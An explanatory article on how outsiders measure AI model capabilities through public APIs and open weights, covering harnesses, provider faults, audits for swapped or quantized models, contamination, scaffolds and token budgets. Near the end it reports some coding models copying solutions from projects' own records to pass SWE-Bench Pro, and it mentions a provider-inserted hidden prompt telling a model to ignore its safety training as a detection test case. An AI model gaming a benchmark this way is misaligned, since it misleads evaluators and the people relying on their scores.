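# Independent capability measurement of AI models through public APIs and open weights

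## What independent measurement is and who does it

Independent capability measurement is the testing of AI models by people outside the companies that build them. Companies normally publish test scores when they release a model. Scores that a developer reports for its own model are first-party results, and scores from anyone else are third-party results. Most outsiders can test a model without asking the developer for anything. They either pay to send it test questions through a public API, as any customer would, or run it on their own machines if the developer has released the weights for download.

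Outsiders measure models themselves because developers gain from high scores. A developer chooses which tests to report and how to run them, and uses the results to win customers and investors. Without third-party results, forecasters charting the speed of AI progress would have only developers' figures to rely on, as would firms choosing a model to buy and governments asking whether a foreign rival has caught up. Those figures can be accurate and still mislead. In April 2026 a US government office, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. V4 Pro looked about as capable as two-month-old American models on the tests DeepSeek had chosen to report, but CAISI (2026) found it comparable to OpenAI's GPT-5, then eight months old, on a set of tests CAISI had fixed in advance. CAISI also repeated one of DeepSeek's own tests and got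 the same score, so the disagreement was more about which tests to count than about any single result.

Anyone who relies on independent scores needs to know how far and why they differ from developers' claims, and what outsiders cannot see. On one widely used science test, the research organisation Epoch AI found mostly small differences for models released between 2023 and 2025. Across a broader set of tests, the differences can amount to months of progress, as with DeepSeek. Outsiders may also miss abilities that a developer's filters keep from customers, and the developer's strongest model may not be on sale.

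### From a question to a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which people use to compare models. GPQA-Diamond, a popular one, consists of 198 difficult science questions with four possible answers each. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* uses it to show how many decisions go into a published score, even for a test with such a simple format.

An evaluator runs a benchmark with a harness, software that sends the tasks to a model, collects the answers and scores them. Epoch and CAISI both use Inspect, an open-source harness from the UK government. The harness wraps each question in a prompt, which has no standard wording. One common harness ends its prompt with an instruction to think step by step, while another requires a last line consisting of "Answer:" and a letter. The harness also sets the temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words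 is, and limits the length of the reply, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). Epoch compared four harnesses and found default temperatures ranging from 0 to 1. When Epoch varied the prompt and temperature on gpt-oss, a downloadable model from OpenAI, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, a spread that chance alone could explain.

The harness then sends the prompt to an application programming interface (API). Through a public API, any customer can pay to send text to a model on someone else's computers and get its answers back. The company whose servers run the model is the provider. If the model can't be downloaded, the provider is usually its developer or a cloud company working with the developer. Any firm with the hardware can provide a downloadable model, and a middleman such as OpenRouter may pick the provider from a long list.

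Requests often fail at this stage because providers reject them when too many arrive, cut replies off early or take so long that the harness times out. The evaluator then has to decide how to count a missing answer. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* prescribes up to 30 attempts, followed by a manual check. Epoch resolves nearly all such errors before it publishes a score, and it considers provider faults the largest source of error in evaluations, especially for newly released models.

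The provider's servers store the model's weights, the numbers (often hundreds of billions) that training has adjusted and that determine how the model responds. The servers use the weights and the prompt to compute a probability for every token that could come next, pick one, add it to the text and repeat the process. Most current models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning can be long. The larger gpt-oss model needs a limit of more than 32,000 tokens to perform as well as it can on GPQA-Diamond, so Epoch had to drop providers that allowed less.

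When the model replies, the harness looks for the answer. For GPQA-Diamond, Epoch AI uses a simple pattern-matching rule that gives no credit to a reply without a line of the form "Answer: C", even if the reasoning is good. One older model, Yi-34B-Chat, averaged 15% over 16 runs, below the 25% expected from blind guessing. For programming tasks, the harness runs the model's code against a set of tests, and for open-ended questions, a second AI model often judges the reply.

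The published score is the average over all 198 questions, so each question is worth about half a percentage point. For a model that answers 80% correctly, the standard error, or typical size of the chance error, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 198), about 2.8 points. A gap of two or three points between two models may therefore be due to chance. Epoch runs most models 16 times on this benchmark, which averages out the randomness in individual replies but not the error from having so few questions.

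A task like fixing a bug in a large program takes more than a single question and answer. To test a model on such a task, the evaluator needs a scaffold, the software around a model that lets it act as an agent. The scaffold gives the model a list of tools, such as reading a file or running a command. It carries out each action the model requests and returns the result, repeating this until the model submits its work or uses up its token budget, the limit on how much it may read and write. Scaffolds range from minimal research versions to commercial products such as Claude Code. Scores on this kind of benchmark depend on both the model and the scaffold. Epoch reports that on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs, switching scaffolds alone changed scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, a Chinese model.

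### Three kinds of access

How much an evaluator can learn about a model depends on the kind of access it has. It may use the public API, open weights, or privileged access. A developer publishes open weights so that anyone with enough hardware can run or modify the model, and grants privileged access only to evaluators it chooses.

| Access | What the evaluator sees | What the evaluator controls | What the evaluator takes on trust |
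|---|---|---|---|
| Public API | Answers; reasoning text and token probabilities only where the provider offers them; never the weights | Prompts, tools, scaffold, token budget, and the settings the provider exposes | That the model behind the name is the expected one and has not changed; that filters have not lowered the score |
| Open weights | Answers, full reasoning text, token probabilities, the weights and every intermediate computation | Everything from the hardware to further training of the model | What the training data contained; that the developer's own scores came from the same weights and settings |
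| Privileged access | Whatever the agreement allows: often answers from an unreleased or unfiltered version, sometimes reasoning text or internal documents, rarely the weights | As with a public API, plus agreed extras such as switching filters off | That the version under test matches the one on sale; the developer's account of its training and its own tests |

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) sort access by depth in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send prompts and read replies. Grey-box access adds some internal information, such as token probabilities, and white-box access exposes the whole model. If a model puts a probability of 0.7 on the correct letter in a multiple-choice question, an evaluator who sees only replies has to ask many times to estimate that figure, while one who can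 read the probabilities gets it from a single request. This works less well for models that reason before answering, because the probability of the final letter depends on the particular reasoning that came before it. Deeper access can also let an evaluator train the model further, which can bring out abilities that no prompt elicited.

Privileged access can be shallower than public access. An evaluator with open weights has white-box access without anyone's permission, and NIST (2026), the US standards agency that houses CAISI, notes that people who host such a model themselves can get around its safeguards. An evaluator invited by a developer may get only black-box access to an early version. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that outside access to the leading systems still depends on the developers' discretion and often stops at a black-box API. An invitation can still matter a great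 deal for measurement. Charnock and colleagues point out that a product's guardrails can obscure what a model can do, and that request limits can leave a customer with too small a sample to draw any conclusions.

Some of these arrangements are expanding. In October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. According to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), OpenAI's pilot for outside researchers looks much narrower than the access the company's chief executive had promised.

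### The measurers

Benchmarking hubs run many models through the same tests and post the results for anyone to use. Epoch AI's hub is unusually open about its workings. According to *A more systematic and transparent AI benchmarking hub* (2025), it stores the prompt, the model's reply and the score for each question. It also shares the code and often posts results on the day a model comes out. Visitors must pass a bot check before reading the logs, to keep the questions out of future models' training data. For FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Epoch shows only the replies to ten public questions.

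Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into one index, which covers 264 models. Of the 59 benchmarks it lists as inputs, Epoch runs 13 itself and takes scores for 32 from other organisations' leaderboards. The index is not entirely independent in the strict sense, because the remaining 14 benchmarks, mostly older tests, use scores that developers reported.

Artificial Analysis, another hub, caters more to buyers, publishing prices and speeds next to its scores. Its Intelligence Index is a weighted average of nine evaluations, with knowledge work, coding, science and general ability each counting for a quarter. Artificial Analysis' *The model intelligence API* lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at its highest setting with an index of 59.1, a price of $20 per million output tokens and an average time of about 25 minutes per task.

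Arena, formerly LMArena, ranks models by public vote instead of scoring them against an answer key. Members of the public put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the reply they prefer. Arena promises in its *FAQ* to share some of the prompts, pairings and vote outcomes with researchers. It also tests unreleased models under codenames by arrangement with their developers, so it does not rely on public access alone.

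University groups rerun the tests behind claims published by developers or other laboratories and report in a paper whether the results hold. They also build benchmarks that other measurers adopt. For example, Carnegie Mellon University's ExploitBench tests whether a model can build working attacks from 41 recent flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web pages' code. Epoch's index includes it, and two governments have used it in their own tests.

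Those governments are the American and British ones. The American office began as the US AI Safety Institute, became CAISI in June 2025, and has since changed names again. Its mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, provides for voluntary agreements with developers and for assessments of American and foreign models. The mandate also includes ensuring American dominance of international standards, so the office has a stake in how Chinese models compare with American ones. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) devotes 21 pages to one Chinese open-weight model and covers its safeguards as well as its abilities. The British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI). Both belong to a network of ten such bodies, which completed its first joint guidance on evaluation in July 2026, according to UK AISI's *International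 evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

Government institutes mix kinds of access, sometimes within a single comparison. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested the hacking skills of Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and published their findings four days before its weights were due. They could run only a selection of tests because of how Moonshot hosted the model. CAISI (2026) reports that Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. The institutes had tested the closed American models with safeguards disabled, to measure the most they could do. Paying customers get those models with the safeguards on, so someone who repeated the test through the public API could well get a lower figure for them.

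## Checking which model is being tested

An evaluator who tests a model through an API asks for it by name, and the provider decides what runs under that name. A general name such as GPT-4o usually leads to whichever version the developer currently recommends, while a dated name such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06 should always lead to the same version. Occasionally a name leads to a different model. In January 2026 the provider Together AI began sending requests for Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, a small open-weight model, to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which is twice the size. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found the switch in Together AI's public changelog (*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, 2026). An evaluator who hadn't read the changelog could have published the larger model's score under the smaller model's name.

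A provider may also run the right model in a compressed form. Developers often publish weights as 16-bit numbers. Quantization rounds them to fewer bits, commonly 8 or 4, so the model needs less memory and often runs faster. The weights of a model with 70 billion parameters take 140 gigabytes at 16 bits and 35 at 4 bits. Rounding slightly changes the probability of each token, and the effect on the replies may be too small to notice. A low-precision copy can still match the original, though, because some models are published that way. OpenAI released most of the weights of gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format.

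*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes why a provider might quietly swap models. An 8-bit copy or a smaller model from the same family costs less to run, and a provider with overloaded servers may send requests to a less busy variant. A provider can also degrade a model's replies by accident. Chauvin and colleagues recount that bugs in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded Claude's replies for weeks in 2025 before they came to light, and at the peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Safeguards may also block a request or redirect it to another model. A developer may enter a special version in a public ranking, as Meta did with Llama 4 on Arena.

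Unofficial resellers add a further risk because they often switch the model behind a name, or shut down, without notice. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) reports an audit of 17 such services, called "shadow APIs", that sell access to well-known models. The auditors found them partly through citations in academic papers, so some published research relies on them.

### How much the provider matters

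Epoch AI tested how much scores depend on the provider by running GPQA-Diamond on five open-weight models through many providers and keeping everything else the same. The models were gpt-oss-120b, GLM-4.6, Qwen3 235B and two versions of Kimi K2. Epoch averaged four runs for each combination. It retried failed requests up to three times and counted those that still failed as wrong answers. This is harsher than how it handles failures for published scores, but it gives results closer to what a less careful evaluator would get.

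Scores differed between providers for every model. Some of the smaller gaps could be chance, but Epoch also traced many of the lost points to specific faults:

- Several providers rejected requests because too many had arrived, especially for GLM-4.6.
- Some returned empty or cut-off replies even though the model had not reached the output limit.
- SiliconFlow, Cerebras and one other provider enforced lower output limits than they advertised, which cut answers short.
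- Amazon Bedrock did not receive the correct reasoning setting from OpenRouter, the middleman, so gpt-oss-120b performed the same at low, medium and high effort.

None of these faults involves a different model, but an evaluator who missed them would still have blamed the model for the provider's mistakes. OpenRouter paid for the requests made through its platform, and Epoch says it kept full editorial control.

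Epoch found that providers served GLM-4.6, then fairly new, noticeably worse than the established Qwen3. New models often have bugs that developers and providers fix in the weeks after release. This is a problem for independent evaluators because interest in a model's score is highest right after it comes out.

Some endpoints can still fall short of the official weights long after a model's release. In August 2026 Artificial Analysis (2026) launched an index that compares endpoints, meaning particular models at particular providers, with a reference copy, meaning the official weights running on hardware it rents or owns. By then gpt-oss-120b was a year old, but some endpoints scored 22% on a test of tool calling, in which a model must request actions in an exact format, while the reference copy scored 37%. Some providers limited GLM-5.2's output so tightly that the model scored half the reference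 or less on hard academic questions. Most endpoints for DeepSeek's V4 Pro matched the reference within the margin of error, and DeepSeek's own endpoint scored slightly above it.

Even the request format can change a model's score. Most providers accept a format that OpenAI introduced, which lets an evaluator use the same code for many models. The Chinese developer MiniMax reported that scores on tau-bench, a test of customer-service agents, differed by 23 percentage points between that format and its own.

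### Comparing an API with a trusted copy

Low scores can reveal a badly configured endpoint, but they are poor evidence of which model is running. Cai and colleagues compared several models with their 8-bit versions. Qwen2-72B scored 82.2% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and its 8-bit version scored 82.0%. On GPQA-Diamond, the 8-bit version of Llama-3-70B scored 33.2%, higher than the original's 29.6%.

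Asking the model what it is doesn't work well either. When Cai and colleagues tried this, the models' answers usually gave the right family and developer, but gave the right size or precision less than 5% of the time. A hidden instruction could also make a model identify itself as something else. Auditors also can't simply check that the API and a local copy give identical replies. Even with the randomness in word choice switched off, replies to 100 prompts never matched exactly, probably because providers' hardware and software do the arithmetic slightly differently. Auditors therefore compare how often the two sources produce particular kinds of reply.

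Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, do this with nothing but text. The auditor's steps are as follows:

1. Choose a set of prompts, for example 25 fragments of Wikipedia articles for the model to continue.
2. Collect about ten replies per prompt from the API and ten from a trusted copy of the model, at the same temperature and maximum length.
3. Pair up replies to the same prompt and count the positions at which both have the same token.
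4. Add the average count for two trusted replies to the average for two API replies, then subtract twice the average for one reply of each kind.
5. Shuffle the replies randomly between the two groups, repeat the calculation many times, and see how often shuffling produces a result as large as the real one.

If both sources run the same model, the three averages are about equal and the result is close to zero. Suppose instead that, on average, trusted replies agree with each other at 12 positions out of 50, API replies agree with each other at 14, and mixed pairs agree at 10. The result is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles reach 6, the auditor concludes that the sources differ. Statisticians call this quantity the maximum mean discrepancy.

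In simulations, Gao and colleagues tried the test on quantized models and watermarked models (marked with a hidden statistical pattern in their word choice). With ten replies per prompt and a 5% false alarm rate, the test detected the change 77.4% of the time in the median case. It nearly always detected a swap between unrelated models, but was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit from 32-bit weights.

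They then tested 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, for less than a dollar per audit. Eleven differed from both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of Meta's weights. All of Perplexity's endpoints failed, and its version of Llama-3 8B was about as far from Meta's as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Perplexity's replies were also less varied than they should have been, so an altered sampling setting may have been the cause. Liang co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed, and he and his co-authors disclosed the connection.

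A failed test does not mean that a model has become worse. On programming tasks, the size of the discrepancy explained only about 40% of the variation in accuracy differences between endpoints. Formatting differences can also cause a failure. In a later comparison, the test flagged Mistral 7B on Hugging Face's service every time because the service dropped the space at the start of each reply, which shifted every character by one position.

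Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) made that comparison in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, while developing a check that depends less on exact wording. The check needs one API reply to each of 100 ordinary user prompts, and 100 replies per prompt from a local copy. The auditor first scores how unlikely each reply is under the local copy. At every position, the copy ranks all possible next tokens from most to least likely, and the auditor looks up the rank of the reply's token. The score is the average logarithm of those ranks.

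The next step is to find where the API's reply falls among the 100 local ones. If it scores higher than 37 of them, its position is 0.37. When the API runs the same model, its reply is just one more draw from the same source, so every position between 0 and 1 is equally likely. Over many prompts, the positions should spread evenly. To measure how far they depart from an even spread, the auditor sorts the n positions from lowest, r₁, to highest, rₙ, and computes

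ω² = 1/(12n) + Σ [(2i − 1)/(2n) − rᵢ]²

where the sum runs over i from 1 to n. Each term compares a position with where it would fall if the spacing were perfectly even. A large total means that the API's replies are too predictable, too surprising or otherwise unlike the local copy's.

Zhu and colleagues measured how often this uniformity test flagged a model, averaging over cases in which the share of replies from an altered model ranged from 0% to 100%. The rate was 86% to 90% when the provider had added a hidden prompt telling the model to ignore its safety training. It was 39% to 64% for 4-bit copies but only 5% to 13% for 8-bit copies, little or no higher than the false-alarm rate. On Hugging Face's service, where the missing space had caused the equality test to give a misleading result, the uniformity test flagged Mistral 7B only 19% of the time.

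The uniformity test needs the model's weights, because the auditor must compute token ranks. The equality test can use text from any source the auditor trusts. *AgentProv* (2026) applies the same idea to agents by comparing how often two endpoints choose each available tool in a fixed set of situations.

A provider can evade these checks by mixing models. When Cai and colleagues drew 20% of the replies from an 8-bit copy of a large Llama model, the equality test did no better than chance. A provider can also recognise a test and send those requests to the genuine model. Any check that uses a public benchmark is vulnerable to this, and so is the equality test, because it repeats each prompt. The uniformity test is harder to recognise because it sends each prompt only once and the prompts look like normal traffic. But Zhu and colleagues have not tried it against a provider that knows the method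 and could reroute the prompts most likely to expose the substitution.

Token probabilities provide stronger evidence than text, but providers can choose not to return them. In March 2025, Anthropic, Amazon Bedrock, Nebius and Mistral did not. *DiFR* (2025) proposes that the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, the number that fixes the model's random choices, so that the auditor can check the reply token by token. This works only if the provider offers that setting. The most secure option that Cai and colleagues discuss is special hardware that certifies which software and weights are running. In their trial with 64 simultaneous requests, the hardware reduced output by less than 3%. But the provider has to install it, and customers have to trust the chip's manufacturer.

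Failing to detect an 8-bit copy is probably not very serious for capability measurement, since those copies score about the same as the originals. But the evidence comes from older models and fairly short answers, and small errors could matter more when a model reasons for tens of thousands of tokens. Cut-off replies and wrong settings can lower scores far more than 8-bit copies do, and an evaluator can often find them by reading the output.

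### Closed models and silent changes

Outsiders have no trusted copy of a closed model. They can compare a reseller's API with the developer's, but they can compare the developer's API only with its own past replies. They may be able to show that something has changed, but they can't confirm that the API originally served the model the developer named.

The best-known comparison of this kind, *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023), tested the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5 on the same questions. GPT-4's accuracy in judging whether a number was prime fell from 84.0% to 51.1%, while GPT-3.5's rose from 49.6% to 76.2%. OpenAI offered the two versions of each model separately, so the study did not uncover a secret swap. But it showed how much a customer's results could change when OpenAI switched a general model name to a newer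 version.

*Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a reply published soon after the study, argued that many readers had mistaken a change in behaviour for a loss of capability. Models acquire their capabilities in a long, expensive training run, which developers don't repeat. Developers then adjust a model's behaviour through cheaper fine-tuning, which can change its response to the same prompt. The reply also found problems with the tests. Chen and colleagues had marked programs as failures if GPT-4 put extra text around them, without checking whether the code was correct. And every number in the first version of their prime test was prime. When the critics tried 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 called almost all of them prime and the June version called almost all of them composite, and neither seemed able to do the task.

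The figures of 84.0% and 51.1% come from a revised study with 500 primes and 500 composites, so the drop remained after that correction. The choice of composites probably explains why the two sides still disagreed about the March version. The critics used products of two primes and excluded any number with a factor below 30. Chen and colleagues drew composites at random from a range in which more than half are even, and a model can recognise an even number without testing whether it is prime. The June version had also stopped writing out its reasoning when asked, and its average reply fell from 638 characters to 4. A different prompt might have brought the reasoning back. Zou told Scientific American, in *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*, that it was very difficult to say whether either model was getting better or worse in general.

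An evaluator who sees a score fall therefore has to try other prompts before concluding that the model has lost an ability. This distinction may matter less to customers, because a product that relies on a prompt breaks when the prompt stops working, even if the model still has the ability.

Repeating whole benchmarks is an expensive way to watch for changes. One project that tested five models four times a day ended after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a much cheaper method. The researchers send the letter "x" and request one token and the log probabilities of the most likely tokens. These values vary a little between requests, partly because servers process several customers' requests together. The researchers therefore compare the averages of 24 hourly readings with those of the next 24, and flag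 a change only if the difference is far outside the endpoint's normal range. In laboratory trials on small models, log probabilities revealed even a single step of fine-tuning. Hourly checks would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1 prices.

They watched 189 endpoints over more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, but most of the endpoints served such models. They found no changes on 19 OpenAI endpoints. When they asked some of the providers about earlier findings, xAI and Fireworks did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius would not give details, though Nebius said it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new hardware or software, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter returned log probabilities.

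In their 2026 paper, Chauvin and colleagues removed the need for log probabilities. They look for "border inputs", prompts for which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At a temperature of zero, most prompts always produce the same first token, but border inputs sometimes produce one and sometimes the other. A tiny change to the weights is enough to make only one of the two appear. The researchers sampled up to five border inputs three times a day on each of 53 endpoints. In 23 days they found lasting changes on eight endpoints, including the one for the Mistral name that Together AI had redirected.

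Most of those 53 endpoints were cheap, so the result is weak evidence of how often the leading closed models change. The method also requires access to the first token the model writes, so it won't work if a model reasons before it answers and the provider hides the reasoning.

### A working procedure

No single test establishes which model is being tested, so evaluators combine several precautions. They first request a dated version or, for open weights, the exact revision of the published files. Dated versions may not stay available; in 2023 OpenAI kept old ones available for only a few months. The raw replies are therefore worth saving, since they may be the only record of the model that can be compared with a later one.

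The evaluator should also choose one provider, instead of letting a middleman pick, and record the provider, date, temperature, reasoning setting, output limit and number of tokens produced. Token counts are especially useful. In Artificial Analysis' comparison, the lowest-scoring endpoints for GLM-5.2 and gpt-oss-120b produced about half as many tokens as the reference copies. Artificial Analysis' *Endpoint Accuracy Index v1.1 Methodology* lists the reference copies' hardware, software version, numerical precision and launch settings so that others can set up the same system.

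Before running anything new, the evaluator tries to reproduce a known score, as CAISI did with one of DeepSeek's. Kimi's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* helps with this by introducing a tool for checking other companies' copies of Moonshot's models and giving reference scores with exact settings. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, Moonshot's own API scored 98.4% at a temperature of 1.0 and a limit of 98,304 output tokens. That score is an average over 32 runs of 30 questions, so about 15 of the 960 replies were wrong. An evaluator who runs the test only once should expect either no mistakes or one, so a single run can expose a badly broken endpoint but not a slightly worse one. The developer's own API is the natural reference, but Epoch notes that it often comes with weaker promises about data security than other providers offer, which matters if the questions are private.

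Finally, the evaluator repeats a small part of the test through an ordinary customer account that the provider can't connect with the main one. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* makes this standard practice. The company's terms forbid providers from detecting its traffic or serving it a different model or level of quantization, and it compares its main account with independent ones to check that they comply. The equality test works here even for closed models, because it compares text from the two accounts and doesn't need the weights. Even if the results match, the provider may be recognising the benchmark questions on both accounts, so the sample should include some questions that the evaluator has written and never published.

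## Choosing the tasks and setting up the test

Once evaluators know which model they are testing, they must decide what to ask it and under what conditions. Some of these decisions barely affect the score, but others change it by more than the difference between a model's score and its successor's, so two careful evaluators can publish quite different numbers for the same model on the same benchmark.

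### Public and held-out tasks

Anyone can download a public benchmark, rerun someone else's test and check the questions for mistakes. But the questions, and often the answers, can end up in a model's training data. This is called contamination, and it lets a model score well by reproducing memorized answers instead of solving the problems.

SWE-bench Verified is especially exposed to memorisation, because its 500 tasks are bugs that programmers had already fixed in popular open-source projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a search for memorised answers in GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. For each task, GPT-5 questioned the model for up to 15 turns, while a judge model checked the answers for details that could only have come from training. All three models could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording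 of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash gave a fix, including the line numbers, from the task's ID alone. OpenAI did not estimate how much memorisation raised the scores, but it stopped reporting them.

A held-out benchmark keeps its questions hidden from the public and from model developers. Scale AI's SWE-Bench Pro, a harder successor to SWE-bench, has 731 public tasks and 276 held-out tasks from the private code of 18 startups. According to Morph, a software vendor that compiles the results, GPT-5.4 scored 59.1% on the public tasks and 43.4% on the private ones. Claude Opus 4.6 dropped less, from 51.9% to 47.1%. Contamination may explain part of these drops, but the startups' code may also be harder to work with.

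Comparing scores on public and held-out tasks is more informative if the two sets are about equally difficult. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) introduces a benchmark with both sets and reports that scores on them differed by only 2.7 points on average and ranked the models in nearly the same order. One would expect this from a new benchmark that has had little time to leak.

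Some benchmarks are semi-private, with a public sample and a hidden remainder. Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), for example, published 112 of the 544 questions in *Humanity's First Exam* and withheld the other 432. Outsiders can see what the questions are like, but they can't check most of them for mistakes. This matters because outsiders have found hundreds of faulty tasks in public benchmarks.

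Testing through an API also makes a held-out benchmark less secret, because the provider receives the text of every question. The evaluator keeps the answer key, but a developer that saved the questions could pay experts to answer them and train on the result. The evaluator has to trust the provider's promise not to do this. Open weights remove this problem because the evaluator can run the model on its own machines, as CAISI can when it tests Chinese models on its held-out PortBench.

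### Fixing the list in advance

An evaluator who runs many benchmarks and then decides which to report can often support whichever conclusion they want. Suppose two equally good models are compared on ten benchmarks, and each has an even, independent chance of winning each one. The chance that the same model wins all ten is 2 × (1/2)¹⁰, or about 0.2%. In the other 99.8% of cases, each model wins at least one, so the evaluator can report a benchmark their preferred model won.

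Writing down the benchmarks, settings and weights before seeing any results prevents evaluators from choosing them to fit those results. CAISI's verdict on DeepSeek's V4 Pro was informative because the list of tests was fixed in advance, so neither CAISI nor DeepSeek could pick the tests after seeing how the model did on them. A fixed list can still be biased if its author knows which kinds of task a model is bad at, but readers can at least judge the list separately from the results.

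Evaluators sometimes have good reason to change a task list. In June 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced SWE-Bench Pro with a test called DeepSWE in its index of coding agents, because some models had copied the solutions from the projects' own records. The news site The Decoder reports that OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, rose from 65 to 76 points and overtook Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.8, which had 73. Neither model had changed, so anyone comparing index scores from May and July would need to know about the switch.

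### Prompts and request formats

The four harnesses that Epoch AI compared use the same GPQA-Diamond questions but different wording for the request. Some also add a system message, a standing instruction that comes before the question.

| Harness | Instruction to the model | System message | Default temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| EleutherAI's lm-evaluation-harness | Think step by step | None | 0 |
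| OpenAI's simple-evals | Think step by step, then end with "Answer:" and a letter | Varies by model; none for reasoning models | 0.5 |
| OpenAI's gpt-oss | Give the final answer as a letter | None | 1.0 |
| Groq's openbench | As in simple-evals, end with "Answer:" and a letter | "You are a helpful assistant." | 0.5 |

These differences seem to matter little for current models. Epoch's scores for gpt-oss ranged from 74% to 80%, but chance could explain that spread, since Epoch saw a similar one when it repeated the test without changing anything. Prompts had more effect on older models, and they still have more effect on tasks that take many steps.

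The format of the request can matter more than its wording. OpenAI reports that its newer format raises scores on SWE-bench Verified by up to 3%, and MiniMax's 23-point difference on tau-bench is far larger. Formats can differ, for example, in whether they give the model its earlier reasoning at the next turn. This doesn't matter for a single question, but a customer-service agent that loses its reasoning after every message may have to start thinking again each time. Tau-bench also uses a second AI model to play the customer, and Epoch notes that the choice of this model can noticeably change the score.

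### One scaffold for all, or the best product for each

Epoch found that the scaffold affects benchmark scores more than any other setup choice. On SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15.

In *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a US non-profit, found even larger differences. CAIS ran every model on Terminus-2, a scaffold that offers only a command line, and also ran some of OpenAI's models on Codex. GPT-5.4 scored 50.5% on Terminus-2 and 54.7% on Codex. Its smallest version, GPT-5.4 nano, rose from 37.4% to 52.1%, and the older GPT-5 gained 25 points. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 51.4% on Terminus-2, which was roughly level with GPT-5.4 on the same scaffold but about three points below GPT-5.4's score on Codex.

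An evaluator has two reasonable options. One is to give every model the same simple scaffold. This makes results easier to compare and reproduce, but it may understate what the models can do, especially those trained to use particular tools that the scaffold lacks. The other is to run each model in the best product available, such as Codex or Claude Code. Scores then come closer to the most the model can do, but they also depend on the product, which may change from week to week. Epoch warns that an evaluator who customises the scaffold for each model may end up tuning it to the benchmark.

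Elicitation is the effort evaluators put into prompts, tools and budget so that a test shows the best a model can do. A shared scaffold gives every model the same modest amount of elicitation. AISI, the British institute, uses a simple scaffold and a tight token limit on its hacking tasks to keep the results comparable, and accepts that this artificially lowers success rates.

Epoch now publishes results from its own standard scaffold and, separately, from Claude Code and Codex. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* describes the standard scaffold as a loop in which the model takes one action, sees the result and gets a reminder of its remaining budget. The model has a command line and two kinds of editing tool, one in Anthropic's style and one in OpenAI's. Scores rose significantly when Epoch upgraded its scaffold, environments and token limits in February 2026. Epoch reran the most important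 models and stopped showing the old results by default, because comparing new models' scores with those from the old scaffold would have overstated the improvement.

How much the choice of scaffold matters seems to depend on the model. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that changing the scaffold altered the cost of open-weight models more than their accuracy, but OpenAI's models gained up to 25 points in CAIS's test. There is therefore no standard correction for converting a score from one scaffold to another, so the scaffold's name has to appear next to the score.

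### Token budgets

A model that runs out of tokens fails the task even if it was about to succeed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how many such failures the usual token budgets cause. It tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, on up to 100 tasks from each of five benchmarks. A model could keep working past its normal memory limit by summarising its work so far, and it could submit up to 999 answers. In half the runs, it was told after each submission whether the answer was right.

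| Benchmark | Subject | Typical budget (tokens) | Larger budget (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Mathematics | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | Expert knowledge | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench | Command-line work | Up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Programming | Up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
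| HealthBench | Medicine | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains are uncertain. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. On Humanity's Last Exam, a hard test of specialist knowledge, models gained 15.5 points when they were told whether each answer was right and 8.3 when they were not. Even the lower figure overstates what a customer would get, because a task counted as solved if any submission was correct, and a customer who didn't already know the answer couldn't tell which submission to use.

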